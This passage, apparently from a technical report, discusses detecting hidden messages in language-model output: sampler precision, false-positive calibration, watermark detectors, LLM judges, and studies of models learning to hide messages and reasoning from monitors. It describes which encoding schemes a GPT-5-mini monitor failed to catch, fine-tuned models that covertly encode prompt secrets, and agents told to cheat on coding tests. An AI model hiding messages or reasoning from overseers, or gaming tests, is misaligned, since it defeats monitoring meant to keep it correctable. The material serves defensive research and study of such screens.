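With perfect random numbers, this method picks every token exactly as often as its probability requires. A rare token is picked only if its random number is about as small as its probability. In float32 on a GPU, however, the random numbers never fall below 2⁻²⁴. A token with a probability of 2⁻²⁶ can therefore reach a result of at most 1/4. Even with the smallest possible random number, it is picked only about 2% of the time, when the results of all the other tokens are below 1/4.

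A contributor to vLLM, a program for running language models, demonstrated this cutoff. tianyu-z (2026), in *[BUG] Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, drew 200 million of the random numbers in float32 and found none below 2⁻²⁴, but found eight in the more precise float64 format. In a simulated contest with 262,144 very rare tokens, those tokens should have won about 33 times. They won 32 times in float64 and never in float32. Both explanations place the problem near 2⁻²⁴, so Fleshman's z-scores alone are not enough to distinguish them.

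A simple check of the sampler can easily miss the fault. In the forum thread *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, a user drew 6 million samples from three outcomes with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the frequencies looked right because none of the outcomes was rare enough to go missing.

The vLLM fix is also optional. In vLLM's *topk topp sampler*, the float64 setting is off by default, so two clean services running the same model can differ in their rarest tokens. The same code can remove much more of the tail through top-k and top-p sampling, which discard the least probable candidates before each draw. If a service used such a filter and the tester forgot about it, a collection the size of Fleshman's could contain no tokens below 2⁻²⁴ and score 8.6. The tester should apply the same filter before computing the expected results, and should compare suspicious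 text with clean output from the same software as well as with the theory.

### Hardware, precision and unknown settings

A model's token probabilities depend on the machine that computes them. The model adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and the result changes slightly with the order of addition, which differs between types of GPU. Fleshman measured the difference as total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sets give to the same group of tokens. Between an Nvidia H100 and an A6000, it averaged 0.8% to 1.4% per token. The difference was about as large on a single GPU between generating a text token by token and scoring it in one pass, so using the same hardware does not solve the problem.

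Small biases in token probabilities hardly matter in one answer, but they become a serious problem when an operator combines many texts. Suppose a bias raises the chance of some class of tokens from 50% to 50.5%. Over 250 tokens, it adds about one token to the count, against a standard deviation of about eight. Over 160,000 tokens, it adds 800, against a standard deviation of 200, which gives a z-score of 4.

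Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, causes larger and more systematic differences. Fleshman gave the original model and a copy the same random numbers and counted how often they picked different tokens. An unquantised copy differed at about 1% of positions, an 8-bit copy at 4% to 5%, and a 4-bit copy at 8% to 12%. A smaller model from the same family differed at 24% to 37%. A tester who scored transcripts with a cheaper copy would be testing against the wrong probabilities.

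Even a change that improves numerical precision can make a model's text look suspicious. Fleshman found that a tester with two copies of a model, one running in a 16-bit format and one in float64, could tell which copy had written a set of comments if the set was large enough. If a service switched formats, its output would therefore differ from its earlier output even though it hid nothing.

If the tester doesn't know the sampling temperature, the test result can be visibly skewed even for a single answer. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable. Say the tester assumes a temperature of 1, the service uses 0.7, and the tester calculates probabilities of 90% and 10% for the only two possible tokens. The less likely token then really has a chance of about 4%. Over 250 such choices, the tester would expect 25 of the less likely tokens but find about 10, which gives a z-score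 of about −3.

A tester who lacks the system prompt can make a similar error. If a hidden instruction asks for British spelling, a tester who scores the answer without it may find "colour", "centre" and "grey" all improbable. The answer would also seem to choose consistently between pairs of interchangeable words, as a synonym code does. Fleshman's tester had none of these problems, so the results come from a better-informed test than an outside auditor could usually run. The operator of a service can avoid these problems by recording the temperature, filters, software version, model version and instructions. Without those records, the operator can still recognise a wrong setting because, like a habit from training, it affects unrelated users alike.

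### Fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples, which deliberately changes its probabilities. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model so that its word choices encode any secret in the prompt. In tests with four-letter secrets, the trained models encoded the whole secret correctly in 9% to 78% of held-out cases, depending on the model and the scheme.

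Standard tests for a model fine-tuned to hide messages would compare its output with the original model's. They measure either divergence or perplexity, which is high when the original model assigns the text low probability. Westphal and colleagues argue that neither measure can single out the malicious model, because harmless fine-tuning shifts both as well. They also prove that a model can hide large amounts of data while both measures stay within the normal range for fine-tuning. The operator may therefore learn from an alarm only that somebody fine-tuned the model, which they probably already knew.

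Testing the text against the fine-tuned model's own probabilities doesn't help either. The attacker has changed the weights but not the sampling software, so the text is correctly sampled from the malicious model. Its PIT values would be uniform, and it would pass every test that Fleshman ran. Tests against a model's own probabilities can reveal tampering with the sampling, but not with the model itself.

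An operator can find out how large a shift is normal by fine-tuning the original model several times on harmless data of a similar kind and amount. A suspect model whose shift falls outside that range deserves attention. But Westphal and colleagues prove that a model within the range may still be hiding messages, so they look for the secret in the model's internal activations instead.

### What watermark detectors get wrong about repeated text

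Watermark detection is an example of a test that can have the right probabilities but count the same evidence several times. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme in which a pseudorandom rule, seeded by the preceding tokens, puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list" before each new token. The watermarked model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. If half of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. An alarm at a z-score of 4 requires about 128 green tokens and has a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens.

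That rate assumes that each token is green or red independently of the others. But the rule always classifies the same token the same way after the same context. If a phrase occurs four times, each of its tokens is green all four times or red all four times. In an extreme case, a 200-token text consists of 50 different combinations of context and token, each occurring four times. The average is still 100 green tokens, but the standard deviation doubles to about 14. Roughly 1.6% of such unmarked texts would pass the threshold, which means about 16,000 false alarms in a million texts instead of the predicted 30.

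Repetition in real text can cause false positives. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an unwatermarked passage about a genus of insects, in which the same word fragments recur. The detector gave it a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Bulleted lists are another common cause, because the same line break and bullet come before every item. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also measured more false positives than the theory predicted.

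All three papers describe the same remedy, which is to count each combination of context and token only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that this brought the theoretical and measured rates much closer together. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* notes that the remedy can also make the detector more sensitive.

An operator searching for hidden messages can also go wrong by treating repeated word choices as independent. Suppose the operator counts how often an answer uses "start" rather than "begin" and compares the result with the model's average. A writer who has used "start" once tends to keep using it, so ten uses are much weaker evidence than ten independent choices. Probability integral transform (PIT) values mostly avoid this problem because the model computes each probability from all the preceding text. By the fifth "start", the model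 may give the word a probability of 99%, so its appearance adds almost no evidence.

Some newer watermarks use a different key for each user, so that the watermark also identifies who generated the text. The detector tries every key and keeps the highest score. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves an upper limit on this method's false-positive rate. The limit rises with the number of keys and falls as the text gets longer. The paper also proposes a method whose limit does not depend on the number of keys.

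The same arithmetic applies to an analyst who tries many possible codes on each transcript. With a threshold of 4 and a thousand independent codes, about 3% of clean transcripts would raise at least one alarm. The analyst would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4 to return to 3 in 100,000, the false alarm rate for a single code.

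## Measuring a detector's false-positive rate

The theoretical false-positive rate of a statistical test is correct only if the test's assumptions hold. They didn't hold for watermark detectors on repeated phrases, or for the standard sampler whose output failed one of Fleshman's tests despite containing no hidden message. A language model that judges whether text looks suspicious has no theoretical rate. In all these cases, the operator has to measure the rate by running the detector on clean text and counting the alarms.

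### Collecting clean text and fixing the threshold

A sound measurement has five steps:

1. Draw clean transcripts at random from the traffic that the screen will cover, so that languages, subjects and lengths appear in their real proportions.
2. Plant test messages in answers from the same model, to the same prompts and of the same length.
3. Set aside whole topics for the final measurement.
4. Train the detector and choose the threshold on the remaining topics.
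5. Freeze the detector and the threshold, then run them once on the topics set aside.

The second step keeps the detector from learning something irrelevant. If the stego examples are longer than the clean ones, a detector can do well by measuring length, then flag every long answer in real traffic. Holding out whole topics guards against a similar shortcut. If answers about tomatoes appear in both training and testing, the detector may recognise clean answers only because they resemble ones it has seen.

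Matching removes some clean answers from the sample. In their main comparison, Dimgba and Williams used only the 104 of their 160 clean answers that could hold all three kinds of message they tested. This excluded answers without a replaceable synonym, which can still raise false alarms. An operator therefore needs a matched set for training and a separate random sample of clean traffic to measure the false-positive rate.

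The fifth step is necessary because a threshold always looks good on the data used to set it. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 clean texts. One text in 100 reaches it, so the false-positive rate appears to be 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.6% (a 95% range). If the operator adjusts the threshold after a disappointing result on the final data, those data have become part of the calibration, and the false-positive rate must be measured again on new data.

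### How many clean texts a claim needs

Suppose a detector raises no alarms on n independent clean texts. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of 1 false alarm in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 clean texts without a single alarm. Each alarm raises the requirement:

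| Alarms seen | 95% upper bound | Clean texts needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700,000 |

A detector's true false-positive rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 clean texts without an alarm, compared with 74% for one with a true rate of 1 in a million.

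Setting an upper bound on the false-positive rate takes fewer clean texts than estimating the rate itself. An operator needs to see around 100 false alarms to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million clean texts.

A small test set leaves the false-positive rate very uncertain. The strict test by Dimgba and Williams produced one alarm in 104 clean texts, which is compatible with a rate from about 0.02% to 5.2%. At those rates, a million clean transcripts would produce about 240 to 52,000 false alarms. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and their detection rate of 50%, anywhere from one in 50 to one in 10,000 alarms could be real.

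All of these figures assume independent texts. If a company sends the same form through a model a thousand times, and the form's layout triggers the detector once, it will probably trigger it nearly every time. A thousand such transcripts say little more about the detector than one does. A common correction divides the sample size by a factor that depends on how similar the transcripts in a group are:

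effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of transcripts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between alarms within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all or none). If 300,000 transcripts come from 3,000 users, 100 from each, and the correlation is 0.1, the effective sample is about 27,500. Seeing no alarms would then support only the claim that the false-positive rate is below about 1 in 9,000. The 104 clean answers came from at most 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty range for that detector's false-positive rate is probably wider than 0.02% to 5.2%.

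Drawing one transcript per user removes much of this dependence, but the operator then measures a false-positive rate averaged over users instead of transcripts. If a heavy user's transcripts often raise false alarms, they will cause far more alarms in real traffic than in this sample.

### When the test material differs from the traffic

Researchers who look for messages in photographs use the term cover-source mismatch for testing a detector on material unlike its training data. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, trained a classifier on photographs from a collection called BOSS. Half of the training images contained messages hidden by a method called UNIWARD. They then tested the classifier on 500 clean and 500 stego images from BOSS, and on equal numbers from two other collections:

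| Test images | False alarms (of 500) | Messages caught (of 500) | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 122 | 419 | 3.4 |
| BOWS2 | 418 | 485 | 1.2 |
| ALASKA | 380 | 397 | 1.04 |

On BOWS2, the false-positive rate rose from 24% to 84%. The detection rate also rose, from 84% to 97%, so an operator who tested the classifier only on planted messages would have thought it had improved, when it was labeling nearly every image as stego. BOSS and BOWS2 each contain 10,000 images of the same size, so comparing the number and size of their images would not have revealed the problem.

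Mismatch does not always raise false alarms this much. When Lerch-Hostalot and Megías compressed the images as JPEGs and used another hiding method, false alarms rose only from 9 of 500 on BOSS to 11 on BOWS2, but reached 57 on ALASKA. The direction of the change also matters. With a third method, moving a detector trained on BOSS to BOWS2 raised false alarms from 142 to 446, while moving one trained on BOWS2 to BOSS raised them from 120 to 178. An operator therefore can't safely infer the effect of one change from the effect of another.

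The same paper proposes a check that doesn't require knowing which images are clean. The analyst hides an extra random message in every test image and trains a second classifier to tell images with one message from images with two. If the first classifier labels an image clean, the second should find one message in the altered copy. The analyst estimates the error rate as half the share of images with inconsistent results.

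On the mixed BOWS2 set, this method predicted an error rate of 38%, and the true rate was 43%. On the 500 clean images alone, it predicted 31% when the true rate was 84%, because the formula's result cannot exceed 50%. Real traffic is probably almost all clean, so an analyst screening text could use the idea to notice a mismatch but not to measure the screen's false-positive rate. They would also need to know the hiding method, at least approximately.

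### Unequal error rates across writers

Detectors of AI-written text test a different hypothesis, but they show how much false-positive rates can vary across real writing. Their developers can use documents from before ChatGPT's release as text that is almost certainly human. People screening for hidden messages lack this advantage because no such date separates clean model output from output that contains a hidden message.

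Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after a professional editor had revised them. The full collection held 135,389 pairs from 2018 to 2025. On those from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Five of the detectors show the spread (in per cent):

| Detector | Original manuscripts | Edited manuscripts |
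|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Park and colleagues used every detector as supplied, without tuning it to academic prose, so the false-positive rates near 100% may reflect thresholds suited to other kinds of text. A rate of 0% doesn't prove a detector is good either, because a detector that never flags any text would also achieve it.

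The edited versions are more informative because the author and content stayed the same. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT raise more false alarms and MAGE fewer, so at least some detectors react to style. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions.) By conventional standards, the shifts in score were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

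In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording (low perplexity). False alarms fell when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when they had it simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary.

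Turnitin, which sells a detector, disputes how far this finding extends. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. In the editing study, some detectors reacted to style even though the manuscripts had a median length of 950 words. But that study did not test Turnitin's product or include native speakers' manuscripts, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

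A model's style depends on who is asking and what for, so the false-positive rate can differ greatly between groups of users, and an average can hide this. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for 95% of the traffic and 10.5% for the other 5%, perhaps because those users write in a language that was rare in the clean sample. The overall rate is 1%, yet more than half of the false alarms come from the small group. To find such a group, the operator has to measure each one separately, and the 3/n rule then applies to each group's own sample.

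### Judges that give tied scores

A statistical detector can usually produce a score with many decimal places, so an operator can choose a threshold that passes almost any share of the clean texts. A language model used as a judge tends to score texts with only a few round numbers, so many clean texts share the same score.

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether AI agents had cheated on coding tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of three agents, they collected honest solutions and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. Most honest solutions scored between 0 and 0.1, and in each case the threshold landed on a tie:

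| Agent | Honest solutions | Threshold | False-positive rate | Rate at the next usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 51 | 0.10 | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 0.05 | 26% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 0.10 | 8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.4, the operator could set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 26% or 2%, but nothing in between, because many solutions tied at one score. The operator could reach exactly 5% by flagging every solution above that score and a random eighth or so of those at it, but chance would then determine which of the tied solutions were investigated.

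A larger sample does not remove ties at the threshold. On 984 honest solutions from another agent, the judge's threshold was 0.30. The false-positive rate was 8.4% if a score of exactly 0.30 raised an alarm, and 5.0% if only higher scores did. On a million clean transcripts, that choice would change the number of false alarms by 34,000. A report on a judge should therefore give the rule and the false-positive rate it produced, as well as the target rate.

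Shiromani and Richter tested the larger sample by repeatedly setting the threshold on a random half of its 984 solutions and measuring the false-positive rate on the other half. The rate averaged 6.6%, with a 95% range of 2.6% to 10.2%. The other three samples were too small for this test. With only 19 to 25 solutions to set the threshold, the rate on the other half could be anything from 0% to 100%.

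### How GPT-5-mini scored clean and encoded answers

Before relying on GPT-5-mini as a monitor, Schulz and colleagues checked how it scored text whose status they knew. They took answers from two datasets, one of maths problems and one of real chatbot conversations, and used a program to encode random values in their formatting. As obvious examples, they put the values at the start of the answer as digits or as arbitrary words. On the monitor's 10-point scale, they counted a score of 3 or less as inconspicuous, so the table gives the percentage of texts that scored higher (a dash marks a combination they did not run):

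| Text | Full maths answers | Openings of chat answers | Full chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from the dataset | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Clean, written by GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message in capital letters | 6 | – | – |
| Message in the length of spaces | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Message in bold, italic or code words | 9 | 24 | 36 |
| Message in bold, italic or code sentences | – | 1 | 7 |
| Message in line breaks | – | 1 | 0 |
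| Message in interjections such as "Hmm." | – | 67 | 80 |
| Arbitrary words at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two rows of clean text show that the measured false-positive rate depends on which clean text is sampled. GPT-5-mini flagged 6% of the clean maths answers from the dataset, but practically none of its own answers to the same questions. An operator who tested it only on its own answers would have concluded that the rate was close to zero. Most groups also contained only 235 to 400 texts, and no alarms in 300 texts can only support the claim that the rate is below about 1%.

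The monitor caught the obvious insertions but couldn't distinguish most of the formatting schemes from clean text. It flagged messages in capital letters as often as clean answers, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1 for that scheme. The messages may still be easy to detect by other means. A short program can count double spaces, and Schulz and colleagues note that a monitor with a description of the scheme could decode the message directly.

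The results for bold, italic and code words suggest that the monitor's instructions matter. Dividing the share of encoded texts it flagged by the share of clean dataset texts it flagged gives likelihood ratios of about 1.5, 5 and 36 across the three columns. The monitor had a different prompt in each column, and only the prompt for full chat answers mentioned that odd features might hide encoded information. But the texts and the number of encoded values also differed, so the prompt may explain only part of the improvement. The ratio of 36 is rough because a 1% rate here represents only about three flagged clean texts.

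A fourth, narrower prompt gives a cleaner comparison. It had the monitor check only whether the text was recognisably working out a running parity, that is, tracking whether a sum is odd or even. On maths answers with digits added at the start, the monitor flagged 96% with the general prompt and 6% with the narrow one. The false-positive rate on clean answers also fell, from 6% to practically zero. Both rates therefore need to be measured again after any change to a judge's prompt.

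### Hidden messages in the "clean" sample

Transcripts from real traffic may already contain the hidden messages the screen is meant to find. If those messages score highly, they push up any threshold the operator sets as a percentile of the sample. The screen then raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more messages.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measured this effect in a general setting for finding unusual items, with 1% or 5% of such items hidden in the reference sample. It also compared ways of cleaning the sample (all figures in per cent):

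| Treatment of the sample | False-positive rate, 1% hidden | False-positive rate, 5% hidden | Detection rate, 1% hidden | Detection rate, 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 2.7 | 1.6 | 37 | 29 |
| Every hidden item removed (an ideal case) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 39 | 41 |
| Most suspicious items removed unchecked | 3.6 | 5.4 | 43 | 54 |
| Only confirmed items removed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 38 | 35 |

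Deleting the most suspicious items without checking them raised the detection rate, but it also deleted ordinary items with high scores. This made the threshold too low, and the false-positive rate exceeded 3%. Removing only the items that someone had confirmed as unusual recovered some of the lost detections without this problem.

Contamination at these levels would be extraordinary for hidden messages, but much rarer messages can still interfere with measuring a very low false-positive rate. If 1 in 100,000 transcripts contained a message, a sample of 300,000 would contain about three. A detector that caught 90% of messages and never raised a false alarm would then have about a 93% chance of raising at least one alarm. The operator should investigate every alarm and exclude it from the false-positive count only after confirming a message. Counting unresolved alarms as false overstates the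 rate if some are real, but that is the safer error when the operator wants an upper bound.

A transcript that ends in an honest solution may also be unsuitable as a clean example. Shiromani and Richter told some agents to cheat, but more than half of the solutions that passed the tests were honest. The judge flagged 35 of 40 such solutions by GPT-5.4. In many of the transcripts, the agent looked for ways to cheat before solving the task properly, so the researchers did not treat these solutions as clean examples. Anyone collecting clean text to test a hidden-message screen needs a similar rule for cases such as when a model considers using a code and decides against it.

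### After the model, the prompt or the traffic changes

A measured false-positive rate applies only to one combination of model, instructions, detector and traffic. The rate can change when an update alters how often the model uses bullet points, or when the detector changes. Schulz and colleagues point out that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, can send requests for the same model name to hosts with different quantisation and software. They fixed the host for most of their models and used a dated version of GPT-5-mini as the monitor.

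An operator can tell these causes apart with two samples. Rescoring a stored set of clean transcripts shows whether the detector has changed, because the text is the same as before. If those scores are stable but fresh clean text from the updated model scores higher, the model's writing has changed, which the stored set alone would not show.

An operator can detect a change with less work by tracking the daily number of alarms. On a million transcripts a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.05% adds 500 alarms, about five times the usual chance variation. The operator can't tell from the count alone whether the cause is an update, a new kind of user or a burst of real hidden messages, but a jump that large is a sign that the old measurement may no longer apply.

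The overall false-positive rate can also change when the mix of traffic changes, even if the model and detector stay the same. In the earlier example, 5% of the traffic had a false-positive rate of 10.5% and the rest had 0.5%. If the smaller group grew to 10% of the traffic, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%. An operator who had measured the two groups separately could calculate the new rate from the new proportions, without collecting more clean text.

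## Estimating how common hidden messages are

Laboratory tests of a detector cannot measure the base rate, because the researchers choose what share of the texts carries a message. In real traffic, investigators can count only the messages they find, and they are least likely to find the best-hidden ones. The number of confirmed messages is therefore only a lower limit on the true number.

Most of the published evidence is about whether models can hide messages when asked. If a model can't, its base rate is close to zero, but knowing that a model can hide messages doesn't narrow down much how often it does.

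### What models can do when asked

Karpov tested how well 34 models from six families could hide digits in the first letters of sentences. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92% of digits correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. Its share of correct digits fell to 46% with ten digits and 12% with fifty. Many other models scored near zero at every length.

Accuracy rose with each version of Claude Opus, from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, averaged over all lengths. But newer models also refused more often, which is partly why the GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused and returned empty answers. A refusal doesn't guarantee clean text, since GPT-5.2 refused the instruction and then partly followed it in 6 of 644 trials.

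In the preliminary test, no model came close to the required accuracy when hiding messages in invisible characters or double spaces. A message in invisible characters is therefore more likely to come from a person or a program than from a model that has only been prompted. But the five models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned to hide messages in spaces reached 95% accuracy after 300 to 1,900 steps.

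Hidden reasoning is much harder. Karpov gave five models problems that they could usually solve with written reasoning but not without it, and told them to hide the reasoning in an answer to another question. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was correct, the monitor did not detect the hidden reasoning, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The success rate was at most 11% in each of the 18 combinations of model and task, and zero in most. Writing full stops helped more than hidden reasoning did. There were 128 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved only with the full stops, and none that it solved only with undetected hidden reasoning.

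Schulz and colleagues found the same gap when they went beyond prompting. The table shows how the three behaviours compare under each way of teaching them:

| Method | Hidden messages | Openly encoded reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, eight models | Accurate and inconspicuous for several models | Helped only GPT-5.5 | Helped no model on the harder of two tasks |
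| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Near-perfect within about 100 steps | Near-perfect almost immediately | 69% of values correct after 760 steps (chance: 50%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95% of values correct after 500 steps | 100% after 100 steps | 95% after 10,200 steps |

In the failures, the models encoded the first few values correctly and then guessed. They had probably worked out those values silently and only copied them into the text, so the hidden text carried a message but did not help them compute the values.

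The exception was the packing puzzle, which involves many arbitrary choices. On that puzzle, the same Qwen model learned hidden reasoning within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, learned it when the prompt described a code but the reward depended only on the final answer and how inconspicuous the text looked. Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents contain many similar arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

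Models can also learn hidden reasoning suddenly. During supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did not get a single full sequence of hidden reasoning right until step 4,300. Its accuracy on full sequences stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 steps. An estimate based on last year's models could therefore go out of date quickly.

A model told to hide information in its text may not do so. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing state slightly better when told to hide its working in first letters (75.6% correct, against 72.1%). GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability. Two of them improved, partly because the encoding instructions also explained the task more fully. Some of the gain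 remained after the researchers gave the comparison group the same explanation, but the first letters matched the correct states no better than chance. Labelling those answers as stego text to measure a detection rate would have counted clean text as missed messages.

### What models do unasked

The experiments gave models an instruction, usually a code as well, and sometimes a reward. The base rate depends on how often models hide messages without this help. Schulz and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what models can learn, not an estimate of how likely hidden reasoning is in deployment.

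Researchers have offered three possible reasons why nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Current training does little to reward hidden reasoning, models may lack enough control over their chains of thought, and the skill may be too hard to learn. Models can easily learn to hide messages in ordinary answers, and doing so requires no control over the chain of thought. If these messages are also rare, the main reason is probably that models gain nothing by sending them.

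A few researchers have looked for hidden reasoning directly by paraphrasing chains of thought. If a model depends on a code in the exact wording, paraphrasing should destroy the code and make the answers worse. Karpov cites two such studies, one by Lanham and colleagues (2023) on a 175-billion-parameter model and one by Roger (2025) on Claude 3.7. Neither found encoded reasoning, and Karpov calls both weak evidence. The models are now old, and a comparison of average accuracy would miss a code that appeared in one transcript in 100,000.

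Karpov also cites a 2025 post by Lopez, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, as documenting real attempts by AI systems at steganographic communication. Such cases suggest that the base rate isn't zero everywhere, but estimating it requires knowing how many conversations they came from.

### Why the base rate depends on the traffic

An ordinary consumer chat usually has no second reader who could decode a hidden message from the model. Most hidden messages in these chats probably come from users, who ask for acrostics or paste in text with invisible characters. The base rate therefore depends heavily on whether the operator counts those cases as steganography.

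Agents that write to each other have a possible reader, but they still need a shared code. In a 2024 study by Karpov and three colleagues, models passed messages of up to 32 bits only with prior coordination. An operator might therefore expect a higher base rate among agents that have worked together before, or that share instructions or memory, than among agents that meet once.

Training against a monitor can reward a model for hiding things. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues in which this kind of pressure produced hidden messages, and work by Skaf and colleagues in which it produced openly encoded reasoning. Other attempts failed. According to Karpov, Roger penalised a small Qwen model for illegible reasoning but did not get ciphered reasoning, and Anthropic found that training against a monitor mostly taught models to write plausible excuses. A model that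 does learn to hide messages may do so in a large share of its transcripts, in which case an average taken from other models would greatly underestimate its rate.

The contrast is greatest among fine-tuned models from unknown sources. Most of them presumably hide nothing, but one trained in the way Westphal and colleagues describe would try to encode a secret whenever the prompt contained one. Suppose an operator hosts 1,000 such models, each with 1,000 transcripts, and one model hides a message in every answer while the rest hide none. The overall base rate is 1 in 1,000, but the rate is 100% for that one model and zero for the others. The operator therefore needs to estimate both the share of models that hide messages and how often those models do it.

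### Two million images from eBay

The search of eBay images in 2001 is a useful precedent, because it covered real traffic and followed up its alarms. After press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, described a search in three stages:

1. A web crawler downloaded about two million JPEG images linked to eBay auctions, leaving out files too small to hold much.
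2. A program called Stegdetect looked for statistical traces of three hiding programs, JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess. These programs overwrite the least significant bits of the numbers that encode the image, which evens out the frequencies of neighbouring values.
3. A program called Stegbreak tried to open the suspicious images by guessing passwords from a dictionary. A correct guess reveals a header that fits the image, such as a plausible message length.

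Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 images, of which 15,000 appeared to contain JPHide messages. The report also puts the flagged share at over 1%, slightly more than these counts imply. About 60 computers together tried some 200,000 words per second as passwords. As a positive control, Provos and Honeyman added images with known messages to every batch, and Stegbreak found their passwords. Stegbreak found no genuine messages in the 15,000 JPHide images.

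Provos and Honeyman considered three explanations: hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet, people were using programs that Stegdetect couldn't detect, or they were choosing passwords that weren't in the dictionary. They favoured the first, arguing that even if most users had been careful, some would have picked a detectable program and a weak password. They cited a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were guessable.

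This argument works only if there were enough messages for some careless users to be among them. How many is enough can be calculated.

### The bound from a search that finds nothing

Let b be the base rate, and let t be the chance that the whole search finds and confirms a message that is there. Each text then produces a confirmed case with probability b × t. If N independent texts produce no confirmed case, the 3/n rule for false-positive rates applies to b × t in the same way:

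b < 3 / (t × N), with 95% confidence

For the eBay search, t is the chance that Stegdetect would flag a hidden message and the password attack would then guess its password. Stegdetect caught 40% to 85% of JPHide messages in photographs from a digital camera, so if a quarter of the passwords were guessable, t was between about 10% and 21%. The base rate of JPHide messages was therefore below about 1 in 67,000 if t was 10%, or 1 in 140,000 if t was 21%. At the lower value of t, the two million images could have contained as many as 30 messages, and finding none would still not have been surprising.

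The same search gives no useful bound for OutGuess, because t was close to zero. Stegdetect caught about 40% of OutGuess messages, but so many passwords seemed to fit each image that Stegbreak couldn't confirm any of them.

The bound can help judge other claims. A mailing-list post, *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall* (2002), contrasts a figure of 0.6% with an estimate by Chet Hosmer of one real hidden message in every 15 to 20 million files. At 0.6%, two million images would contain 12,000 messages. If these had been made with JPHide, the search should have confirmed at least 1,200. At Hosmer's rate, the images would contain about a tenth of a message on average, so finding none is not evidence against his estimate.

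For a screen on model text, t depends as much on how the alarms are checked as on the detector. Suppose a detector screens a million transcripts and flags half of the hidden messages, and analysts can confirm 60% of the real messages it flags. Then t is 30%, and if the analysts confirm no messages, the upper bound on the base rate is 1 in 100,000. If they have time to check only a random tenth of the alarms, t drops to 3% and the bound rises to 1 in 10,000.

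An upper bound on the base rate also limits precision, the share of alarms that are real. If fewer than 1 in 100,000 texts contain a hidden message, a detector with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate produces at most about one real alarm in every 2,000.

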